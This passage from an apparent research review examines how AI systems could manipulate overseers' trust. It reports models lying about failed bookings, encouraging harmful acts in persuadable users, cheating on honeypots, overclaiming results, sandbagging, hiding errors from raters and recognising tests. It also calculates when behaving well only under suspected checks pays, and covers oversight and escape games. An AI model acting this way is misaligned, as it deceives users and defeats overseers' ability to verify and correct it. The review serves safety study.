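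Yu and colleagues then added the robot's estimate of the player's trust to its reward whenever that estimate was below 0.5. (One passage of the paper gives the opposite rule, but the formula and the results fit this one.) Deceptions that the cards would expose fell from 3,484 to 192, but deceptions that would stay hidden rose from 454 to 1,468. Total deception fell by more than half, while the hidden share rose from 12% to 88%.

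Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance, since the robot helps the team without damaging trust. But a reward for trust is just as high for bad advice that nobody discovers as for honest advice. When trust was low, players also judged the opponent correctly only 42% of the time with this robot, compared with 73% when the robot was rewarded only for the team's success and 53% when its advice was random.

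In a later paper, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, limited how much a trust bonus can harm the task. They give every state of the mission a value, Φ, based on the level of trust, and pay the robot a bonus at each step of

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the rate at which the robot discounts future rewards. Over a whole mission the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on where trust starts and ends. The robot therefore can't profit by repeatedly losing trust and winning it back. Guo and colleagues prove that the loss in task performance stays within a chosen limit as long as Φ doesn't differ too much between the possible final states.

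The proof doesn't cover how the robot gains trust. The robot's honesty again depends on the assumption that only good performance raises trust. All three papers also represent people with a few lines of mathematics. But Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues with human participants, in which a robot that planned only for the task could end up with less of its partner's trust.

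### Picking out the users who can be persuaded

A language model that talks to millions of people needs to predict which of them an attempt at influence will work on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to do this from users' ratings alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new model.

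At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket and its booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

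Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the therapy users persuadable, so that only these users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The background text implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when just 2% of users were persuadable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the text didn't describe the persuadable users as gullible, so it could pick them out by other cues.

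A small calculation shows why telling users apart matters. Suppose harmful flattery gains one unit of approval from a persuadable user and loses one unit with anybody else. If 2% of users are persuadable, flattering everyone loses 0.96 units per user, while flattering only the 2% gains 0.02. But the model must be very accurate. If it recognises 90% of the persuadable users, it gains approval overall only if it mistakenly flatters fewer than about 1.8% of the others. That accuracy was probably easier to reach with simulated profiles than it would be with real people, who give less consistent clues.

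Targeting a few people also makes the behaviour hard to find. When 2% of users were persuadable, the trained model scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Williams and colleagues tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

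These are small models from 2024, and no real users took part. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that larger models are better at choosing targets. OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o did use real users' ratings, but it left open whether a model trained on such ratings would single out the most persuadable users.

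Paid raters are harder to target individually because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general. A personal assistant that remembers months of conversation with someone could tailor its tactics to that person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports that Salvi and colleagues found GPT-4 more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. That experiment concerned persuasion in general, and people can change their minds on an issue without coming to trust the system that persuaded them.

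Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also model how people might come to rely on an assistant that understands them well. In their model, the probability that someone uses the assistant is

e^(−cd²)

where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of those values, and c sets how quickly use falls as the distance grows. If the picture is perfect, the person always uses the assistant, even if the values they share no longer suit the world around them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". The formula is an assumption and leaves out how capable the assistant is. It describes a person who relies on an assistant because it agrees with them, which is also how flattery would work.

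### Predicting expert judgement

More capable systems don't automatically become better at predicting what people will approve of. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher will prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

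The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic work. Scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and only Fable 5's was distinguishable from guessing, and only narrowly. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But the scores show no clear sign of the steady improvement one would expect from the argument.

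The models' mistakes suggest that they misjudged what the researchers cared about. Each proposal answered a question about safety research. The models focused on how well it did so, despite instructions in the scoring guide for both humans and models not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy, which Baig and colleagues take as a reason to think that future models could close the gap.

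Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' past judgements, the kind of information a system would need to model a particular overseer. The examples helped only some of the models. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Even a crude rule can be useful for shaping trust, because a system that has learned that a reviewer likes a technique can mention it in every proposal, whether or not the technique suits the problem.

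People are also hard to predict because they disagree. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from misreading, and a system can't learn much about a reviewer whose verdict depends on a misread sentence. One commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Effort does seem to matter for Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

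*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with human researchers' work in four fields, and finds that the AI systems fall well short of the human communities' taste. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. So these systems had learned more about how a good proposal looks than about what makes one succeed. An overseer who judged mainly by presentation would overrate them, even if the systems had no model of that overseer.

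Automated graders may be easier to model than people. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but the two skills could well develop separately. A developer can run an automated grader millions of times during training, and a system can learn a great deal about what the grader rewards without learning anything about the people the grader stands in for.

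### When a better model favours shaping

In the earlier model, with no penalty for discovery, shaping becomes worthwhile at a budget of a(v/2k)², where a is the productivity of honest work. If a better model of the overseer doubles both k and v, this threshold doesn't change. If it also makes honest work four times as productive, because the system stops doing things nobody wants, the threshold quadruples and shaping becomes less attractive. A better model of the overseer therefore makes shaping more attractive only if it multiplies k by more than it multiplies v√a.

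A system is most likely to manage an overseer's trust when the overseer reacts to things other than quality and the system knows what those things are. If a reviewer approves work only when it is good, predicting approval means predicting quality, and the system can use that knowledge only to do better work. If the reviewer also responds to length, confidence or agreement, the system can learn to supply those instead. To do this, it needs information about the particular reviewer or about a weakness that most people share.

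TASTE measures how well a model predicts a verdict but doesn't separate these two uses of the prediction. An experiment could separate them by giving a system one reviewer's past decisions and asking it to present both sound and flawed work to that reviewer. If seeing those decisions increased approval of the flawed work more than approval of the sound work, that would be direct evidence that the knowledge favours shaping.

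## Knowing when behaviour is being tested or watched

Most overseers check only a sample of a system's work, either by inspecting some of its real tasks or by setting it invented ones before release, and use the results to decide how much to trust it. Few developers, for example, restart the server to check every change a coding agent makes. A system that can tell which tasks are checked needs to behave well only on those, rather than on every task, to be sure of a good result. In the earlier model, this ability lowers p, the chance that someone discovers the shaping.

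To behave differently when it is tested or watched, a system needs a clue before it acts. Staged tests often supply one, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists synthetic data, inconsistent replies from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. But a developer who inspects a random sample of finished tasks gives no warning, so the system gains nothing by looking for one. Evaluation awareness (recognising that the present situation is a test) therefore weakens staged tests much more than it weakens random checks on finished work.

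### What recognising a check is worth

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and its overseer checks 50 of them, or 5%. Behaving well takes the agent one unit of effort per task, such as running a repair before reporting that it works. An agent that always behaves well uses 1,000 units and passes every check.

Another agent behaves well only when it suspects a check. It spends effort on the checks it recognises and on false alarms, which are ordinary tasks it mistakes for checks. It fails every check it misses and loses some trust each time. The last column of the table shows how large the loss per failure must be, in units of effort, before the agent would do better by always behaving well.

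| Checks recognised | False alarms on ordinary tasks | Effort spent | Checks missed | Loss per missed check needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 25 | 20 |
| 80% | 20% | 230 | 10 | 77 |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 2.5 | 362 |
| 99% | 1% | 59 | 0.5 | 1,882 |
| 95% | 50% | 523 | 2.5 | 191 |

If an agent guesses at random whether it is being checked, consistent good behaviour is the better choice for it when the loss from each failed check is above 20 units. If it recognises 95% of checks and has a 5% false alarm rate, that loss must exceed 362 units, because behaving well only when it suspects a check saves the agent 905 units of effort and it fails only two or three checks.

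Let s be the share of tasks the overseer checks, h the share of checks the agent recognises, and f its rate of false alarms. The loss needed to deter it is then

1 + (1 − s)(1 − f) / (s(1 − h))

The number grows so quickly because the agent also learns from the absence of clues. When the agent that recognises 95% of checks and has a 5% false alarm rate notices nothing suspicious, the chance that the overseer is checking falls from 5% to about 0.3%. The overseer would have to check half of all tasks for a loss of 20 units to be enough again.

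False alarms help the overseer. The agent in the last row recognises 95% of checks but also suspects half of its ordinary tasks, so it behaves well on about 523 tasks instead of 95.

The calculation assumes that behaving well has some disadvantage for the agent. If an honest report takes no more effort than a misleading one and brings the same reward, the agent gains nothing by telling tests apart from real work. The calculation also assumes that once an agent recognises a test, it knows what will count as passing, which is often untrue.

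### Measuring recognition

Researchers often measure how well a model recognises tests using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They show the model many transcripts and ask how likely each is to come from a test. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher figure than a randomly chosen real conversation. Suppose a model gives two tests 0.9 and 0.6, and two real conversations 0.7 and 0.2. The test gets the higher figure in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that gives every test a higher figure than every real conversation scores 1.

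In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests, as half of them did. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. On ordinary chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, while human reviewers scored 0.81. The models' explanations mentioned clues such as formatting and synthetic web pages, and some named the exact benchmark.

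These scores convert approximately into the rates in the table. If the model's figures for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to recognising about 75% of tests with 25% false alarms, and an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to recognising about 88% with 12% false alarms. If 5% of tasks are checked, deterring the agent would take a loss of about 60 units in the first case and 140 in the second.

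But AUROC depends only on how a model's probability estimates rank the transcripts. A model could score a perfect 1 and still give every transcript a more than 50% chance of being a test, which would make it treat all its work as a test. The models Needham and colleagues studied did guess "test" more often than they should have. A system with this bias would often behave well even when nobody was checking.

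### The dispute over model size

If models get steadily better at recognising tests as they grow, developers can expect their tests to become less reliable with each larger model. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported such a trend in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, which covered 15 downloadable models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They concluded that awareness of being tested follows a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a given amount always multiplies its awareness by the same factor.

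The researchers examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt, rather than asking the models whether they were in a test. They used 203 pairs of short examples, with one example in each pair suggesting a test and the other normal use. At each layer, or stage of the model's computation, they subtracted the average activations for normal use from the average for tests. This gave them a direction in the space of activations, which they used as a linear probe. They then measured how far the activations for 400 other prompts pointed in that direction and calculated an AUROC, which measures how well the probe separated test prompts from normal ones, with 0.5 being chance. Each model's score was the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC of its best layer.

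The evidence for a power law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues name five sizes of Gemma 3 but only two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one of GPT-OSS. They left out the Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with size, from the main analysis because its results were anomalous and earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some test data in training. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score on their best layer. Chaudhary and colleagues plot a trend line but don't state its exponent, which a forecast based on the law would need.

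Two papers from June 2026 found no such law. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the same kind of probe to 11 models, using the same paired examples and the same 400 prompts. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters.

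Manek also tested whether the models had memorised the prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, no model could reproduce much of the rest, and Qwen did no better than the other families. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen's uneven curve, though the models may still have read general discussions of AI testing.

A researcher can use a probe to find the distinction in a model's activations, but the model itself may not be able to use it. When Manek asked the models directly, the small Llama model with the best probe score was right in only 51% of its usable answers. Gemma 2's answers became less accurate as model size increased, from 77% correct at 2 billion parameters to 51% at 27 billion.

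In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to classify 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection. A tenfold increase in parameters raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

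The best of these models, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Under the bell-curve assumption, it recognises about 66% of tests and mistakes about 34% of non-tests for tests. Ten times the parameters would add another 0.07, a modest gain that would bring those rates to 71% and 29%.

Even that may overstate how well these models understand their situation. Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separate style from purpose, so some tests read like casual requests and some real requests read like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, little better than guessing, because it had been relying on format. Testers could keep such a model from recognising a test by writing it in an everyday style.

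The power law therefore looks doubtful as a general rule about size. But the argument about trust concerns capability, which parameter count measures poorly. Developers also make models more capable through later training, where Nayan and colleagues found the larger effect. Neither they nor Manek tested models above 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the models that developers now use as agents.

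### Recognition in frontier models

Developers of the most capable models report growing awareness of being tested. OpenAI finds that its more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to identify. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put awareness at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. During tests, some models searched for the grading program by looking for files with names like "grader.py".

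In OpenAI research covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a model that was asked whether it was in a test correctly identified standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time. This doesn't put the model in the fourth row of the table, because a model that called everything a test would do just as well, and the question itself may arouse suspicion. Needham and colleagues found that seeing such a question led some models to conclude that they were in a test.

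Anthropic uses a more demanding measure, based on whether awareness affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company applied it to Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator reviews transcripts of automated behavioural audits, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence of awareness is weak or unconnected to the model's actions. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link the awareness to a concrete choice.

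| Claude model | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The rise fits the claim that more capable models react to tests more often. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed behaviour. The model might have behaved better, worse or merely differently because it suspected a test, and the change might have been large or trivial. Audits also differ from ordinary use, so we can't infer from the 43% how often Mythos 5.2 treats a real user's request as a test.

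Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same way regardless. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". If a model had it, its test results would be a fair sample of its behaviour even if it recognised every test. The 43% appears to count failures of invariance, since cases were counted only if the awareness shaped a choice, but how serious those failures were is unknown.

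According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its measures are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Models may also understand more about how people monitor them than researchers think, which would weaken confidence that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

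Counting how often a model mentions a test is an incomplete measure of whether it notices tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examines models that may change their behaviour without stating what they have noticed. In scenarios designed to reveal harmful behaviour by agents, most of the open models hardly ever said they suspected a test. Their words alone could not show whether they had noticed nothing or had noticed without saying so.

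### One added sentence

A simple way to measure the effect of awareness is to tell a model about the test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The task was a honeypot, which offers a tempting shortcut to see whether the model takes it. In one condition, peralice began the prompt with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

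| Share of runs with cheating | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor both with and without the reminder. Cheating fell by 87% with the reminder, from 53% to 7%, but by 40% without it. A tester who always included the reminder would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a broader set of honeypots and found almost no cheating in most of them. Yet the model exploited a flawed task from an established benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap. In some honeypot runs, it also claimed that its solution used slightly different numbers from those in its code. peralice's provisional view was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as the earlier Opus 5.5. The low overall cheating rates of recent models, such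 as the 4.1% for Fable 5.2 in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, could therefore partly reflect recognition of the tests.

This is weak evidence for a general trend. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tested only one change of wording in one honeypot, and chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, which can exaggerate an effect. After a commenter raised doubts, peralice dropped the original title, which had called the model paranoid. The 34% is also not an estimate of cheating in real use, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the sentence.

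### OpenAI's comparison of tests and real use

To learn whether a test misrepresents a model's behaviour, researchers need to know what the model does outside it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looking at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. For six models, they compared success on a safety test about respecting warnings with success in similar situations from real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

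All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so if they were trying to look good, they failed. They did notice the test more often, since their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose help explain why. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Success fell to 22.8% when a model thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. The gaps between the test and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

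Those figures alone could be misleading, because some test cases may have been both easier to interpret and easier to pass. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when they stated the test's correct purpose and fell when they stated an incorrect one. This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behaviour.

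It may also explain why one sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The sentence announced a test and added that the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour, which suggested that cheating would count against the agent.

Results from a smaller model are similar. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines what Qwen3-32B writes when it suspects a test. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it supposed that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it supposed that the user was testing its boundaries. Recording only whether the model suspected a test would not have distinguished these cases.

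In the OpenAI comparison, Hsu and Arnesen could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, and they studied six models from one company on one kind of decision. Real warnings may also have been clearer or easier to obey than invented ones. The test was still useful for ranking models, since those that scored better tended to do better in real use.

This test made the models look less safe than they were, which is reassuring in one respect. But their behaviour depended on what they thought the grader wanted, so a later model with the same tendency and better guesses might behave more safely in the test than in real use. Needham and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could usually pick out a test's purpose from a list, but could identify it only about half the time when asked an open question. As with the predictions in *TASTE*, greater general capability may not bring better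 guesses.

### When awareness pays

A system that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, or may change it without gaining anything. Nayan and colleagues measured several aspects of detection, behaviour and susceptibility to control, and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. They also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, but it fell to 12.2% when the introduction said that the situation was real. A researcher who had tried only the grader introduction might have concluded that the models were behaving well because they expected to be graded.

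Even the direction of the change varies. Hobbhahn reported that suppressing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, as one would expect if models behave better when they think someone is watching. An Anthropic experiment by Qi and colleagues found the reverse in a model deliberately trained on flawed tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model normally refused to help with a terrorist plot, but helped when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This behaviour would increase an overseer's trust only if the grader rewarded compliance and the overseer looked only at the score.

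An agent that recognises a test but misjudges its purpose can lose most of the advantage of recognising it. If the earlier agent, which recognises 95% of checks and has 5% false alarms, misjudges the purpose of 40% of the checks it recognises and fails them, it fails 21.5 checks instead of 2.5. The loss needed to deter it drops from 362 units to about 42, as long as an agent that always behaved well would pass without having to guess the purpose of the checks. As the agent gets better at guessing a test's purpose, its incentive to behave selectively grows, even if it recognises no more tests.

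The benefit also depends on what the overseer does with the result. A developer usually trusts a system more when it does well, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities may bring tighter restrictions. Anthropic's Risk Report considers the possibility that a model would "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on) such a test to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. In that case, a developer who saw only a low score could not tell whether the system lacked the ability or had hidden it.

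## The gap between what humans can check and what systems do

The checking gap is the difference between what a system does and what its overseer can verify with acceptable effort and expense. Even an unannounced inspection may not show an overseer whether the system did a task well. A developer who restarts a server can see within a minute whether the database errors have gone. But if the developer asks a coding agent to secure the program against attack, thorough and superficial work may look the same until someone breaks in.

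A checking gap lowers v, the visibility of real work, because overseers can't reward a difference they can't see. If the agent closes ten security holes instead of five and the developer can't tell, the additional work earns the agent no extra trust, while a confident summary of the security work still does.

If the overseer can verify only half of what matters about a task, each unit of quality brings half as much trust. In the earlier model with constant returns to shaping and k = 0.5, lowering v from 4 to 2 reduces the real work worth doing from 16 units to 4. A system with a budget of 25 then puts 84% of it into shaping instead of 36%. The gap also lowers p, because the overseer has fewer ways to discover shaping. When each unit of shaping had a 2% chance of losing 30 units of trust, shaping was never worthwhile. If the gap halves that chance as well as v, shaping becomes worthwhile at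 any budget above 25.

### What a rater with a partial view rewards

Most theory about reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that the rater sees everything the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the case where the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file that omits some events. The rater forms a belief about what happened and scores the work by its expected value under that belief, so training favours whatever looks best to the rater. The paper identifies two resulting failures, "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification".

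Deceptive inflation means scoring higher by making the rater overestimate the work. In Lang and colleagues' example, an agent tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. A failed installation is worth −5 to the user, and not trying is worth 0. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user minds a hidden failure more than a visible one, so it is worth −(5 + r). But an empty log could also mean that the agent never tried. If the user thinks there is a probability q that the log conceals a failure, the log looks worth −q(5 + r), and hiding failures scores better than reporting them when

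q < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, training favours honest logging only if the user is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If r is 5, that threshold drops to 50%.

Overjustification means doing worse work in order to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan next steps. In their software example, an agent installing NumPy, a library for numerical work, can use the default setting, which shows no message on success, or one that prints a long log the user doesn't want to read.

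Suppose a quiet success is worth 5, a success with the long log 4, and a visible failure −1, and half of all attempts succeed. A quiet installation is best for the user, but training doesn't favour it at any level of user trust. If a user who sees no message puts the chance of a quiet success below 30%, training favours the long log. Above 30%, it favours skipping NumPy and letting the user assume that it is installed.

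The long log gives the user an accurate picture, so it doesn't shape trust. It still leaves the user worse off, so making overseers more suspicious only partly solves the problem that humans can't check everything systems do.

Lang and colleagues consider cases where events fully determine what the rater sees. They prove that if training settles on behaviour that is not truly the best, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best behaviour that the ratings fail to favour. The theorem does not include capability as a variable or quantify the harm. It also does not cover agents that tell the rater what they did, as coding agents do in their reports.

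Training can partly correct for the rater's limited view if it accounts for that view. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. Training that used the rater's exact beliefs produced it in three, though in one of those by luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors, because the ratings were consistent with more than one possibility for what the user wanted. A developer would also rarely know a real rater's beliefs so precisely.

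### An experiment on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for deceptive inflation with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

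The training rewards imitated hurried human judgement. For the reading task, the rewards came from reward models trained on people's evaluations or preferences. For the programming task, the model got a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly tried simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The freelancers had three minutes for each answer, though reading the passage properly would take perhaps 15 minutes. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

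| Setting | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rise was 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setting and 18.3 in programming, though the models were hardly more accurate than before. The students even spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the student thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less.

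Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on how much of this effect would occur in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were given only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, the reward models could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given only the opening of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Wen replied that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either, but the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

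Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy barely rose above chance.

The replication therefore weakens the claim about ordinary training but supports the point about visibility. Correct answers were rewarded when the grader could compare them with the story, but otherwise training had little to reward besides the argument.

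Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would approve from a properly trained model. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly standard training brings it out. Both studies also compare a model before and after training rather than a weaker model with a stronger one.

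### Rating overseers and systems separately

Capability could help the overseer as well as the system, now that AI models do some of the overseeing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both effects by having language models play four games against each other. Each model got one rating as a "Guard", who oversees, and another as a "Houdini", who tries to get past the Guard. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

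1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at the game to be equally low for all models too weak to play it, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and then level off. The slope of the rising part shows how much each role gains from a more capable model.

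| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

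The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points more capable in general. Debate's much higher figure is hard to compare with the others because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

These estimates allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Stages help only in games that already favour the overseer. Suppose Guards start with a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and both ratings rise one for one with that ability. A single check on a model 400 points more capable succeeds half the time. If the Guard instead checks a model halfway between the two, which then checks the stronger one, each check succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the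 time. Without the initial advantage, a single check succeeds 9% of the time, and two checks both succeed only 6% of the time.

In three of the four games, the overseer gained more than the system from the same increase in general ability. This is evidence against the idea that greater capability always favours the system's influence over its overseer. But the low success rates show how much less effective an overseer is when it is less capable than the system, and human overseers don't improve with each generation of models.

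Even Backdoor Code, the game that favoured the system, gives only mixed support to the argument about shaping trust. More capable models were more likely to write a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape detection by the Guard.

The games are simplified, and Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive. In Wargames, the Houdini only described its escape, and another language model decided whether it had succeeded. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of capability, because a model can win votes by pleasing users.

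### Tools that multiply faster than checks

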